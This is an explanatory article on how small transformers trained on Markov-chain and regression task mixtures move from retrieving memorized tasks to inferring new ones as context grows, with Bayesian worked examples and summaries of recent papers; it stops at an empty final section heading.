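# How transformers switch between strategies as the context grows: Markov chains, regression, classification and language models

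## What does it mean for a model to change strategy as its context grows?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a sequence of symbols, which may be pieces of words, digits or arbitrary tokens, and returns a probability for every symbol that could come next. Attention layers gather information from earlier positions in the sequence, and small feedforward networks process that information. Both use numerical weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights so that the network gives higher probability to the symbols that actually come next. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network always computes the same function from input to probabilities.

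In-context learning is the adaptation of such a network's predictions to the text or examples in its input, with no change to the weights. The term became common after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 received each task purely as text, for instance as a few worked examples followed by a new case. Without further training, it could translate, unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic, though it struggled on some other tests. The word "learning" is a little misleading because, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, a deployed model's weights no longer change, so it does not learn in the usual machine-learning sense.

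A model can be a fixed function and still behave very differently on short and long inputs. Context length is the number of symbols or examples the model has read before a given prediction. The model's predictions may follow one simple rule after 20 symbols and another after 400.

### Why researchers use small models

Changes of strategy are hard to study in a large language model, because nobody can write down the ideal prediction for the next word of a newspaper article. Researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on artificial data whose best predictor they can calculate. According to *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024), such tasks let researchers control the data, compare the network with established algorithms, and have a better chance of working out which procedure it carries out. But a two-layer network trained on ten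 symbols is very different from a language model, so applying findings from these small networks to language models requires separate evidence.

Much of the artificial data comes from Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process that moves among a set of states, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The entry in row i and column j of its transition matrix is the probability of moving from state i to state j, so each row sums to 1.

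In a Markov chain with two states, A and B, suppose an A is followed by A with probability 0.9 and by B with probability 0.1, while a B is followed by either with equal probability. Over a long run, the share of time the chain spends in each state approaches a fixed value, and these values make up its stationary distribution. The share of A must equal 0.9 times the share of A plus 0.5 times the share of B. Since the two shares sum to 1, they are 5/6 for A and 1/6 for B.

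Someone who has a sequence from this chain but not the matrix can count how often each symbol occurs (unigram statistics) and how often each symbol follows a given symbol (bigram statistics). In a long sequence, the unigram frequencies approach the stationary distribution, and the bigram frequencies approach the transition matrix. A predictor that uses only unigram frequencies will give A a probability of about 83%, whatever the previous symbol. The true probability is 90% after an A and 50% after a B, so the prediction is close after an A but far off after a B. Given enough data, bigram frequencies get both cases right, and looking back more than one symbol doesn't improve the prediction.

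The usual measure of how wrong a set of predictions is, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two probability distributions and equals zero only when they are identical. For a true transition matrix T with stationary distribution π, and a matrix T̂ of predicted probabilities, the version most relevant here is

KL(T̂ ‖ T) = Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ T̂ᵢⱼ log(T̂ᵢⱼ / Tᵢⱼ)

The inner sum scores the predictions made after state i, and the outer sum weights each state by how often the chain visits it. For the unigram predictor on the two-state chain, the result is about 0.058 with natural logarithms. KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the two matrices inside the inner sum changes the result to 0.064. The same measure can also compare a model's predictions with those of a candidate rule instead of with the truth. A low value then means that the model behaves like the rule, whether or not the rule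 predicts well.

### Mixtures of tasks

A network trained on a single Markov chain could simply store that chain's transition matrix in its weights. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used many chains in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. Before training, they drew a set of between 4 and 2,048 random transition matrices over ten states, depending on the run. For each training sequence, they picked one matrix from the set and generated 512 symbols from it. The sequences had no label identifying which chain produced them.

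This is a task mixture, a training set in which each sequence is drawn from one of many tasks. Here, each task is a Markov chain, and task diversity is the number of distinct tasks in the mixture. Because Park and colleagues generated fresh sequences at every training step, their two-layer transformer was unlikely to be trained on the same sequence twice. The setup is useful because the transformer could still memorize the chains. They tested each model on seen tasks, meaning new sequences from chains in the training set, and on new tasks, meaning sequences from chains freshly drawn in the same way. Papers often call the second kind of test "out of distribution", although the new chains come from the same random source as the training chains and only their matrices are unfamiliar. A model that predicts well on seen chains and badly on new ones is relying on memorized matrices.

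The same design can be used for much more than Markov chains. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as any function with adjustable parameters and a mixture as a finite set of such functions, with the parameters drawn at random from a wider distribution. In linear regression, for example, a task is one set of coefficients, and the context is a list of inputs with their noisy outputs. Edelman and colleagues instead draw a new Markov chain for every training sequence, so there is no finite set of chains to memorize.

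To measure error at a chosen context length, Park and colleagues used a chain to generate ten sequences of that length, each ending in a different state. The model's next-symbol probabilities after each sequence filled one row of T̂. They repeated this 30 times and averaged the KL divergence. Their standard length was 400 symbols, but the procedure works at any length, so it can show whether error changes with context.

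### Three different changes

Papers in this area describe models "transitioning" from one strategy to another, and the word covers at least three different comparisons.

One is a change over training. Edelman and colleagues saved copies of a network as it trained and compared each copy's predictions with those of simple rules. Early copies gave every symbol roughly equal probability. Later copies predicted from unigram frequencies, and then, quite suddenly, from bigram frequencies. The copies have different weights, so this compares different functions, even though they come from the same training run.

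Another is a change across models trained with different task diversity. Park and colleagues trained separate networks on different numbers of Markov chains and compared them after 839 training steps. Error on new chains fell only slowly as the number of training chains increased, then dropped abruptly at 64. Above 64, there was almost no gap between error on seen chains and error on new ones.

The strategy change that matters most here happens within a single trained model. We can test for it by giving the model longer and longer inputs and checking at each length which rule its predictions resemble most. Because the weights stay fixed, any difference between short and long inputs must come from the context.

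It's easy to mistake evidence about the first two for evidence about the third. Maps of strategy against training time and task diversity usually give each trained model one label. Park and colleagues made their main measurements at 400 symbols, so their labels may not hold at 20. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) reproduced the Markov-chain results in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, but they averaged the divergence over all positions in the sequence, which can hide a switch partway through. Wurgaft and colleagues predict a model's outputs as a weighted average of two rules, one built on the seen tasks and one on the wider distribution. The weights depend on training time and task diversity but not on position in the sequence, so the mix is the same at the fifth symbol as at the hundredth, although each rule's own predictions sharpen along the way. (When they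 vary "context length", they mean the length of the sequences in a whole run, not the quantity defined above.) Their formula fits very well overall, with a mean R² of 0.97 in linear regression, where 1 would be a perfect fit, but it could still fit poorly at short contexts.

Training and task diversity do, however, determine what a change over context can look like. A copy saved early in training, when the network can only count single symbols, has no bigram rule to switch to, however long the input. A network trained on an endless supply of fresh chains has no stored chains to retrieve. The training objective matters too. In the Markov-chain experiments it averages the prediction error over every position in the sequence:

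Loss = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(sₙ₊₁ | s₁, …, sₙ)

Here p is the probability the network gives to the symbol that came next, and N is the number of positions. The network must use the same weights to predict the next symbol after three symbols and after three hundred. If different rules work best at those two lengths, a network that combines them can achieve a lower loss than one that applies a single rule throughout.

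### Getting better is not the same as switching

Almost any sensible predictor improves with more data, and this alone doesn't count as a change of strategy. A fixed rule can make very different predictions as the context grows. For example, a bigram rule for ten symbols might add one to every count so that no symbol gets zero probability. The first time a symbol appears, the rule gives each possible successor a probability of 1/10. If the symbol has appeared three times before and was followed by a 7 twice, the rule gives 7 a probability of (2 + 1)/(3 + 10), or 23%. After 300 appearances, 200 of them followed by a 7, the probability is 201/310, or 65%.

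Here, a strategy is a fully specified prediction rule that closely matches a model's outputs under given conditions. A model changes strategy as its context grows when one rule fits its outputs best at short context lengths and a different rule fits best at long ones. The trained network is a single function throughout and does not deliberately choose between rules. Describing it as switching between two rules is useful when both are simple and together account for nearly all of its outputs.

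We sometimes can't tell from a model's outputs which rule describes it correctly. In models trained on many chains, Gibson and colleagues found predictions early in training that were close to two different unigram rules, one that relies on memorized chains and one that doesn't. The rules were hard to distinguish because both gave every symbol nearly equal probability.

Even a clear match does not show how the network computes its predictions. The best-known mechanism for bigram prediction is the induction head, an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and retrieves what followed them. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that could not form one. It averaged a summary of every neighbouring pair in the sequence and passed the average to a further feedforward network. With a large enough summary and enough training chains, its performance approached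 that of the same ideal bigram predictor, so two different mechanisms can produce nearly the same predictions. Park and colleagues describe the attention patterns in their models as consistent with their proposed rules, and say that experiments which intervene on the network would be needed to confirm them.

### What such a change looks like

The simplest case is a switch from unigram to bigram statistics. After 30 symbols from a ten-state chain, a typical symbol has appeared about three times. A bigram rule then predicts from roughly three observations, while a unigram rule can use all 30. By 400 symbols, the bigram rule has around 40 observations and captures structure that the unigram rule misses. A network could reasonably follow the unigram rule early in the sequence and the bigram rule later.

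A second kind of change is from retrieval to inference. In retrieval, the model uses the context to identify which memorized task applies, then predicts with that task. In inference, it estimates the task from the context alone. Park and colleagues trained a model on 16 chains, stopped training at step 26,357 and gave it sequences from new chains. As the context grew, the error rose and then fell, whereas on chains seen in training it only fell. They attribute this pattern to retrieval at short lengths, where the model settles on the wrong stored chain, followed by a shift towards using the symbol frequencies in the sequence itself.

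For large language models, the corresponding proposal is that they move from task recognition to task learning as the context grows. A prompt might contain film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". A few examples may be enough for the model to recognize the task as sentiment classification, which it already learned in training. If the labels are swapped, so that favourable reviews are labelled "negative", a model that only recognizes the familiar task will still give the ordinary labels. To give the swapped labels, it has to learn the mapping from the examples, which may take more of them.

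## Which strategies can a model trained on a fixed set of Markov chains use?

The Markov-chain task uses a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 chains, each with ten states. It is simple enough that we can write down every plausible prediction rule and calculate what it predicts. Park and colleagues drew each row of a chain's transition matrix from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters set to 1, which makes every possible set of ten probabilities equally likely. A row may be nearly even or put most of its probability on two or three next states.

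Each row of a chain's transition matrix has ten probabilities that sum to 1, so it has nine free numbers, and the chain has 90. Memorizing four chains therefore means storing 360 numbers, compared with 184,320 for 2,048 chains. Some chains appear more often in training than others because Park and colleagues also drew the selection probabilities at random, but the exact values made no interesting difference to their results.

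A network can lower its loss on this task by retrieval or by inference from context, and either approach can use unigram or bigram statistics. Combining these options gives four strategies.

### Retrieval

Suppose the training set contains K chains. Chain k has transition matrix T⁽ᵏ⁾ and stationary distribution π⁽ᵏ⁾, and training uses it with probability pₖ. After reading the context s₁, …, sₙ, a retrieval strategy gives each chain a weight wₖ and averages the chains' predictions:

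P(next symbol is j) = Σₖ wₖ T⁽ᵏ⁾(sₙ, j)

Here T⁽ᵏ⁾(sₙ, j) is the probability of moving from the current symbol to j in chain k. Bayes' rule gives each chain a weight proportional to its prior probability times the probability that it would produce this context. The weights sum to 1.

Unigram retrieval calculates the second factor as if the symbols were independent draws from the stationary distribution:

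wₖ ∝ pₖ · π⁽ᵏ⁾(s₁) · π⁽ᵏ⁾(s₂) ⋯ π⁽ᵏ⁾(sₙ)

Bigram retrieval uses the transitions:

wₖ ∝ pₖ · π⁽ᵏ⁾(s₁) · T⁽ᵏ⁾(s₁, s₂) · T⁽ᵏ⁾(s₂, s₃) ⋯ T⁽ᵏ⁾(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)

The "unigram" in unigram retrieval refers only to how the strategy identifies the chain. To predict the next symbol, the strategy still looks up the current symbol's row in that chain's transition matrix. If the chain was in the training set and has a distinctive stationary distribution, unigram retrieval will eventually predict as well as bigram retrieval.

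Park and colleagues call both strategies "fuzzy" retrieval because the prediction is a weighted average over all the stored chains. Several chains may have substantial weight when the context is short, but as it grows, a single chain usually gets nearly all of it. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found this gradual reweighting inside a six-layer transformer trained on three six-state chains. The mixing weights they estimated from the network's activations closely followed those given by Bayes' rule as the context grew.

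### Inference from context

Unigram inference predicts each symbol in proportion to how often it has appeared. If c(j) is the number of times j occurs in the context, then

P(next symbol is j) = c(j) / n

The current symbol makes no difference to this prediction. Bigram inference, in contrast, looks only at what has followed the current symbol so far:

P(next symbol is j) = (c(sₙ, j) + 1) / (c(sₙ) + C)

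Here c(sₙ, j) is the number of times j has followed the current symbol, c(sₙ) is the number of earlier occurrences of the current symbol, and C is the number of states.

Gibson and colleagues show that adding 1 to each count follows from how the chains are drawn. If every possible row is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives exactly this formula. Bigram retrieval and bigram inference are therefore both Bayesian predictors and differ only in their prior, the probabilities they assign to chains before reading any symbols.

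*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) reuses this task and calls the two priors memorizing and generalizing. The memorizing prior contains only the training chains, and the generalizing prior is the whole distribution they came from. We call the corresponding rules the memorizing predictor and the generalizing predictor. On average, no rule beats the memorizing predictor on training chains or the generalizing predictor on new ones.

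The model does not need to count triples or longer runs. Aswadi and colleagues explain that two sequences are equally probable if they start with the same symbol and contain the same number of each transition, in any order. For example, AABAB and ABAAB both start with A and contain one AA, two ABs and one BA. The first symbol and the pair counts therefore contain all the information about the chain that is in the context.

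The unigram strategies discard some of that information, and papers define unigram inference differently. Nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of random chains' stationary distributions, so Gibson and colleagues approximate it and also add 1 to each single-symbol count, giving (c(j) + 1) / (n + C). Park and colleagues add nothing to the counts. After five symbols, their version gives zero probability to at least five of the ten states, and the training loss would be infinite if one of those states came next. A trained network therefore can't be following that version exactly at very short lengths. After a few hundred symbols, the two versions are nearly the same.

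### One context, four predictions

The four strategies give different predictions in a small example. Suppose the training set has only two chains, equally common and both over the symbols A and B. One switches symbol with probability 0.9 at every step, and the other switches with probability 0.1. The context is ABABABA, and we want the probability that B comes next.

Unigram inference counts four As and three Bs, so it gives B a probability of 3/7, or 4/9 with 1 added to each count. Bigram inference counts only the symbols that followed the three earlier As. All three were Bs, so with 1 added to each count, it gives B a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.8.

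Unigram retrieval cannot distinguish the two chains. It ignores the order of the symbols, and both chains spend half their time on each symbol, so any seven symbols have the same probability, 0.5⁷, under either chain. The two chains keep equal weights however long the context is, and the prediction is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.5.

Bigram retrieval uses the six transitions, all of which are switches. The frequently switching chain produces them with probability 0.9⁶ and the other chain with probability 0.1⁶, so the odds are 531,441 to 1 in favor of the frequently switching chain. Bigram retrieval therefore predicts another switch with probability 0.9, to five decimal places.

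| Strategy | Name in Park and colleagues | Name in Gibson and colleagues | Chance of B after ABABABA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | Uni-Ret | 1-Mem | 0.5 |
| Bigram retrieval | Bi-Ret | 2-Mem | 0.9 |
| Unigram inference | Uni-Inf | 1-Gen | 3/7 (about 0.43) |
| Bigram inference | Bi-Inf | 2-Gen | 0.8 |

Yan and colleagues call bigram retrieval "Bayesian task retrieval" (M1) and bigram inference "extrapolative task learning" (M2). Gibson and colleagues use almost the same abbreviations for the conditions under which a network follows 1-Mem and 2-Mem, so M2 means inference in one paper and retrieval in the other. Yan and colleagues also found both of their modes within a single trained network, and a model must have both to switch between them as its context grows.

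### How much context each strategy needs

The example also shows that retrieval can work quickly when the model has memorized the right chain. After three symbols, ABA, bigram retrieval gives B a probability of 0.89. Bigram inference gives 0.67, because it has only one relevant transition to count, from A to B.

With ten states the difference is much larger. Gibson and colleagues calculated each rule's loss on sequences from a set of 128 training chains. Bigram retrieval came close to its best performance after about 100 symbols, while unigram retrieval needed about 1,000. Bigram inference kept improving but matched bigram retrieval only at about 10,000 symbols. Unigram inference was the worst of the four throughout.

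Retrieval is fast because it only has to choose among the stored chains, and each transition multiplies the odds in favour of the true one. For random ten-state chains, the average factor is about 2.5 when the true chain is compared with another random chain. Single symbols are much less informative because the chains have fairly similar stationary distributions, with each state typically taking up about 7% to 13% of the time. By a rough calculation, a single symbol multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. On a logarithmic scale, that is around a tenth as much evidence, which fits the tenfold difference in context length.

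Storing more chains makes it harder to identify the right one, especially for unigram retrieval, because more chains have similar stationary distributions. When Gibson and colleagues held the sequence length at 256 and increased the number of chains, the loss of unigram retrieval rose and eventually passed that of bigram inference. The losses of the other three rules changed little.

Bigram inference is slower because it has to estimate 90 numbers from scratch. Once the context is long, its expected KL divergence from the true chain is roughly 90/(2n), half the number of free parameters divided by the number of symbols, n. This is about 0.1 at 400 symbols and less than 0.005 at 10,000. Unigram inference has fewer numbers to estimate, so its sampling error becomes negligible sooner, but its total error levels off above zero. For the two-state chain in the previous section, it levelled off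 at 0.058.

For both inference strategies, these errors are the same on seen and new chains, apart from chance differences between the chains, because neither strategy uses the stored chains. On seen chains, bigram inference needs 10,000 symbols to catch up with bigram retrieval, but the training sequences have only 512. A network that could carry out bigram retrieval accurately would therefore have a lower loss throughout training than one that follows either inference strategy. A real network may not have learned all four strategies equally well, so these errors alone don't determine which one it follows at a given length.

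### Why retrieval can get worse with more context

When the chain is new, retrieval cannot find it among the stored chains. More context does not necessarily help. It makes retrieval better at picking the stored chain that most resembles the new one, but that chain can be a worse guess than the average of all the stored chains.

We can see this with the same two stored chains if the context comes from a new chain that switches with probability 0.6. Before any transitions, bigram retrieval gives the stored chains equal weight and predicts a switch with probability 0.5. The KL divergence of that prediction from the truth is 0.02. Each switch in the context multiplies the odds in favour of the frequently switching chain by nine, and each repeat divides them by nine. After 50 transitions we would expect 30 switches and 20 repeats, which gives odds of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The predicted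 probability of a switch is then 0.9, and the KL divergence is 0.23, eleven times its initial value.

The weights concentrate almost entirely on one chain because Bayes' rule only compares the stored chains with each other. The possibility that none of them is right has a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that probability.

In this small example, the result depends on the new chain. If it switches with probability 0.8, the same process lowers the error from 0.22 to 0.04. With ten states, settling on one stored chain is usually harmful. Park and colleagues tested why in an appendix. They drew a new chain and measured its KL divergence from the nearest chain in a large random set, which stood in for the training set, and from the average of the distribution that all the chains came from. They repeated this with 30 random seeds while varying the number of states and the size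 of the set. As the number of states grew, the divergence from the nearest chain rose quickly while the divergence from the average stayed relatively constant, so the average was the better guess for chains with many states. Adding more chains to the set changed this only mildly.

The number of dimensions explains this. A two-state chain has two free numbers, so it is a point in a square. A few dozen random points cover the square well enough that a new point nearly always has a close neighbour. A ten-state chain has 90 free numbers, and in a 90-dimensional space even 2,048 points are so sparse that the nearest one is far from a new point.

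For chains drawn in this way, a predictor that uses a row from a random other chain has an expected KL divergence from the true row of 1 − 1/C, or 0.9 for ten states. A predictor that gives every state equal probability, which is what the average of a large set of chains comes to, has an expected divergence of only about 0.53. The nearest stored chain can therefore beat the average only if it is much closer than a typical one and is close across most of its ten rows, because retrieval takes all of them from the same chain.

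Given enough context, bigram retrieval selects the stored chain T⁽ᵏ⁾ that minimizes KL(T ‖ T⁽ᵏ⁾), where T is the true chain. Park and colleagues measure prediction error with the two matrices in the opposite order, so the selected chain may not be the stored chain with the lowest error.

They also tried a context unlike anything in training, the repeated pattern 0, 1, 2. The model generated a continuation by always choosing its most probable next symbol. Earlier in training, when its predictions matched bigram inference, it continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. The formula predicts this, because after a single repetition the correct successor already has the highest count. With more training, the model's predictions came to match bigram retrieval. It then generated a sequence typical of the stored chain with the most similar transitions, and its accuracy fell to one in three.

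### Are these the right four strategies?

Park and colleagues checked whether other rules would describe their trained models as well as these four do. They first fitted a weighted average of the four to the models' outputs. The error was very small, with squared differences in probability of around 0.001, and slightly larger where one strategy was replacing another during training. They then added four arbitrary rules to the average, including one that always predicts state 0. These received almost no weight, and the weights of the original four barely changed.

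They also considered two more serious candidates, which identify a stored chain in the usual way but predict from its stationary distribution instead of the row for the current symbol. One of these received a small weight when there were many training chains, but its predictions were similar to those of unigram inference, because with thousands of stored chains, some stationary distribution is always close to the observed symbol frequencies. Neither improved the fit enough to keep.

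Another problem, raised by Aswadi and colleagues, is that comparing predictions can fail to distinguish retrieval from inference. Before the context contains any transitions, the memorizing predictor for our two chains gives a switch a probability of 0.5, because it averages 0.9 and 0.1. The generalizing predictor has a very different prior, which makes every switching probability equally likely, but it also gives 0.5.

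Their solution is to have the model generate a long continuation one symbol at a time, starting from an empty or partial context, and then estimate a transition matrix from the completed sequence. They repeat this many times. In the two-chain example, each sequence from the memorizing predictor would switch either about 90% or about 10% of the time, while sequences from the generalizing predictor would show switching rates across the whole range. The spread of the estimated matrices therefore reveals the prior, or the posterior when the context isn't empty. Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to transformers trained on Markov chains and two other families of tasks. The results confirmed an earlier finding, based on predictions alone, that models trained on few tasks resemble the memorizing predictor and models trained on many tasks resemble the generalizing one.

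## Why would a good predictor change strategy with more data?

Retrieval predicts well after little context if the model has stored the right task. Inference needs more context but also works on tasks that were not in the training mixture. A predictor that can't know in advance which kind of task it faces does best by combining the two, weighting each by how well it has predicted the context so far. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how quickly those weights should shift.

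### Two predictors and a weight

The memorizing and generalizing predictors are not specific to Markov chains. Wurgaft and colleagues define them for any mixture of tasks, as averages over tasks:

M(next) = Σₖ p(task k | context) · p(next | task k, context)

G(next) = ∫ p(w | context) · p(next | w, context) dw

The sum in M covers only the tasks in the training mixture, while the integral in G covers every task w that the underlying distribution could produce. In both, the weights are posterior probabilities, which are the probabilities Bayes' rule assigns to the tasks given the context.

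Now suppose a predictor allows for both possibilities: the current task may be a stored one or an unseen one. Its prediction is

P(next) = (1 − u) · M(next) + u · G(next)

where u is the posterior probability that the task is unseen. This has the same shape as the formula that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to trained transformers, but they leave transitions within a context to future work. Here, u depends on the context, and Bayes' rule gives its log odds:

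log [u / (1 − u)] = log prior odds + Σᵢ log [G(sᵢ) / M(sᵢ)]

Each term in the sum compares the probabilities that the two predictors assigned to symbol sᵢ just before it appeared. If G does better by a steady amount on average, the log odds rise roughly in proportion to context length. If the log odds are L, then u = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ), an S-shaped function of L. It stays near 0 while L is well below zero, equals one half when L is zero, and levels off near 1 as L becomes large.

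Two things determine how fast L rises on an unseen task. Retrieval eventually settles on the nearest stored task, and from then on it loses a fixed average amount per symbol, equal to the KL divergence KL(true task ‖ nearest stored task). Inference pays the estimation cost already described for Markov chains. With d free parameters, it is about d/(2n) per symbol at length n, which adds up to (d/2) log n over the whole context. Putting these together gives

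L ≈ log prior odds + n · KL(true ‖ nearest stored) − (d/2) log n + a constant

The second term grows faster than the third, so L eventually becomes positive for any task that differs from all the stored ones. If the task is a stored one, the KL divergence is zero and only the estimation term remains, so L falls and the predictor relies more and more on retrieval.

### A worked example with coins

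Suppose a model has memorized two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.8 and one with probability 0.2. It assigns each a prior probability of 0.495. The remaining 0.01 goes to an unknown coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The model then reads flips of a new coin, exactly 60% of which are heads.

A particular sequence with h heads and t tails has probability 0.8ʰ · 0.2ᵗ under the first memorized coin. Under the unknown coin, its probability is h! · t! / (h + t + 1)!, the average over all possible biases. The next flip is then heads with probability (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). After 50 flips, the sequence is about 32 times as probable under the unknown coin as under the 0.8 coin. The prior odds were 49.5 to 1 in favour of the 0.8 coin, so the unknown coin's weight is only 39%.

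| Flips | Weight on the unknown coin | Predicted chance of heads | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.058 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.081 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.056 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.031 |
| 60 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.60 | below 0.001 |

With no flips, the predictor averages 0.8 and 0.2, which happens to be close to the true probability. After 20 flips it puts nearly all its weight on the 0.8 coin, and its error is four times as large as at the start. The weight on the unknown coin passes one half at about 55 flips, and by 100 flips the prediction is correct to two decimal places.

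This rise and fall is the early ascent mentioned earlier, and here it occurs in a predictor that applies Bayes' rule perfectly. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) proves that the same thing can happen to an optimal predictor in a regression model whose prior concentrates around a few known tasks. The main condition is that predictions based on the most misleading known task are worse than those the predictor makes with no examples. The 0.8 coin meets this condition because predicting 0.8 has a KL divergence of 0.092 from the truth, compared with 0.020 for the initial 0.5.

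### What moves the crossing point

The prior has a fairly small effect on the crossing because it enters through its logarithm. Cutting the unknown coin's prior weight from 0.01 to 0.001 moves the crossing from about 55 flips to about 78.

The evidence per symbol matters much more. When 60% of flips are heads, the 0.8 coin's average log probability per flip is about 0.105 nats (units of natural log) below that of the true coin. When 70% are heads, the gap is only 0.028 nats, and the crossing comes at about 230 flips. A new task that closely resembles a stored one can therefore keep the predictor in retrieval for a long time, though retrieval also causes less error in that case. If 80% of the flips are heads, the weight on the unknown coin falls from 0.01 to 0.002 over 100 flips.

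To measure how much estimation delays the crossing, we can replace the unknown coin with one whose bias is fixed at the correct value, 0.6. The crossing then comes at about 37 flips, so estimating that one number delays it by about 18 flips. A ten-state Markov chain has 90 numbers to estimate, but each symbol also provides more evidence, because a random wrong chain loses almost nine times as much per symbol as the 0.8 coin does here.

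### Is the Bayesian crossing point the best one?

At the first flip, the unknown coin's prediction of 0.5 is already closer to 0.6 than the memorized coin's 0.8 is, but the unknown coin takes 55 flips to gain most of the weight. Bayesian weights depend on the prior and all past predictions, so one predictor can keep most of the weight long after another has become better.

Statisticians call a related delay the catch-up phenomenon. *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) explains that a model with more parameters often needs more data before it predicts well. By the time it starts to predict better than a simpler model, its early errors have made its posterior weight so low that Bayesian averaging barely uses it until its later predictions make up for them.

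*Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) proposes a remedy called the switch distribution. It puts a prior on plans such as "use the simple model for 30 symbols, then the complex one", rather than on single models for the whole sequence. Such a plan uses each model where it predicts better, so the complex model doesn't have to make up for its worse early predictions.

When the data really come from its prior, Bayesian averaging is already optimal on average, and the chance that any other predictor gives the sequence 100 times as much probability is at most 1 in 100. Some Bayesians told the authors that a large gain from switching just shows that the original models or prior were bad and should be improved. The authors agree that a Bayesian who believes the prior can't expect a large gain, but they point out that such gains occur in many practical situations.

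The objection is weaker for a transformer, because the network doesn't have to average its rules in a Bayesian way. Training rewards low loss at every position, so a network could learn to use a complex rule as soon as that rule predicts better. This matters especially for the choice between looking back one symbol and looking back several, because the longer rule has more to estimate. The log-odds formula explains why a crossing should exist and what should move it, but a trained network could cross earlier than the formula predicts.

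### A prior with only stored tasks never leaves retrieval

The coin example depends on the 1% prior weight we gave to the unknown coin. Without it, the predicted chance of heads would settle at 0.8, just as bigram retrieval settled on the wrong stored chain in the previous section.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a much more general version of this result for independent samples. If the true distribution lies outside the support of the prior (roughly, the set of distributions to which the prior gives any weight), the posterior concentrates on the supported distributions with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. When the support is a finite list of training tasks, the predictor ends up predicting as if the nearest task were the true one. Its error may rise and fall as weight moves between tasks, but it can't settle below the error of the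 nearest task.

The memorizing predictor therefore cannot switch to inference, however long the context, although with a thousand evenly spaced coins the nearest one would be so close that the difference would be undetectable. This inability to switch is a difficulty for any explanation that treats the transformer as an ideal predictor of its training data, because that ideal is the memorizing predictor. A network that switches must either give some weight to unseen tasks or fall short of the ideal in some other way.

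Giving a little weight to unseen tasks barely increases training loss. Suppose a network trained only on the two memorized coins behaves as if the unknown coin had 1% prior weight. It still gives every training sequence at least 99% of the probability that the memorizing predictor would, so its total loss on a sequence of any length is higher by at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Over 100 flips, that is at most about 0.0001 nats per flip. Training therefore exerts almost no pressure to remove this weight, although this doesn't explain why a network would acquire it.

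Direct evidence shows that trained networks can depart from the memorizing predictor by more than this. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression with eight coefficients and up to 16 noisy examples per sequence. The generalizing predictor here is ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks the estimated coefficients towards zero. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely followed that of the memorizing predictor. With more tasks, the transformer did much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks and worse on the training tasks. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training data from the same tasks brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. The memorizing predictor could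 not solve new tasks at any number of training tasks they tried.

Simple imprecision in how the network stores tasks is not enough to explain the result. A network that can't store thousands of tasks precisely might store a blurred version of each, which would give some prior weight to unseen tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each stored task with a Gaussian cloud centred on it, using the width that worked best on new tasks. The blurred predictor did better than the original, but the transformer still beat it.

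They call the transformer's behaviour "non-Bayesian". Wurgaft and colleagues disagree, because ridge regression is also a Bayesian predictor, with a wider prior. They argue that a preference for simpler rules during training can lead a network to ridge regression. The disagreement is largely about which prior is right. The experiment compares different trained models and averages over all positions in the sequence, so it shows that a network can end up far from the memorizing predictor, but not that a single network moves away from it partway through a context.

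Lin and Lee state explicitly that a language model, too, can learn a new skill from examples only if its prior probability for that skill is above zero. A cruder rule than the ideal generalizing predictor, such as unigram inference, could also serve as the fallback if it predicts the new task better than the nearest stored task does.

### A smooth change can look abrupt

The combined predictor calculates M, G and u in the same way at every length, and only the value of u changes. That change can still look sudden on a graph. For u to rise from 10% to 90%, the log odds must increase by 2 log 9, or about 4.4 nats. In the coin example, that takes a little under 50 flips. If the net evidence were 0.5 nats per symbol, it would take about nine symbols, and an experiment that measured the model only at lengths of 50, 100, 200 and 400 would show a jump.

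In a real change of computation, one part of the network would stop determining the output and another would start. This is possible in principle, since Gibson and colleagues found different circuits for retrieval and inference in their Markov-chain transformers. In bigram inference, the second attention layer acted as an induction head, while in bigram retrieval it spread its attention widely over the sequence. But they compared networks at different stages of training and with different numbers of chains, so their results don't show whether a single trained network switches between the circuits as its context grows.

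Sequences of equal length but different content can help distinguish the explanations. With 33 heads in 55 flips, the weight on the unknown coin is 0.51. With 36 heads it is 0.07, and with 30 heads it is 0.97, although differences of three heads are common by chance. If a network weighs evidence in this way, it should switch at different lengths on different sequences, and averaging over many sequences will hide how quickly it switches on each one. If it has learned to change rules at a fixed position, the content should not affect when it switches. A network whose switch point depends on content could still be using two circuits, with the evidence controlling how much each contributes. To find out, researchers would have to disable one circuit at several context lengths and measure how the predictions change.

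## How does the dominant strategy change with context length in the Markov-chain task?

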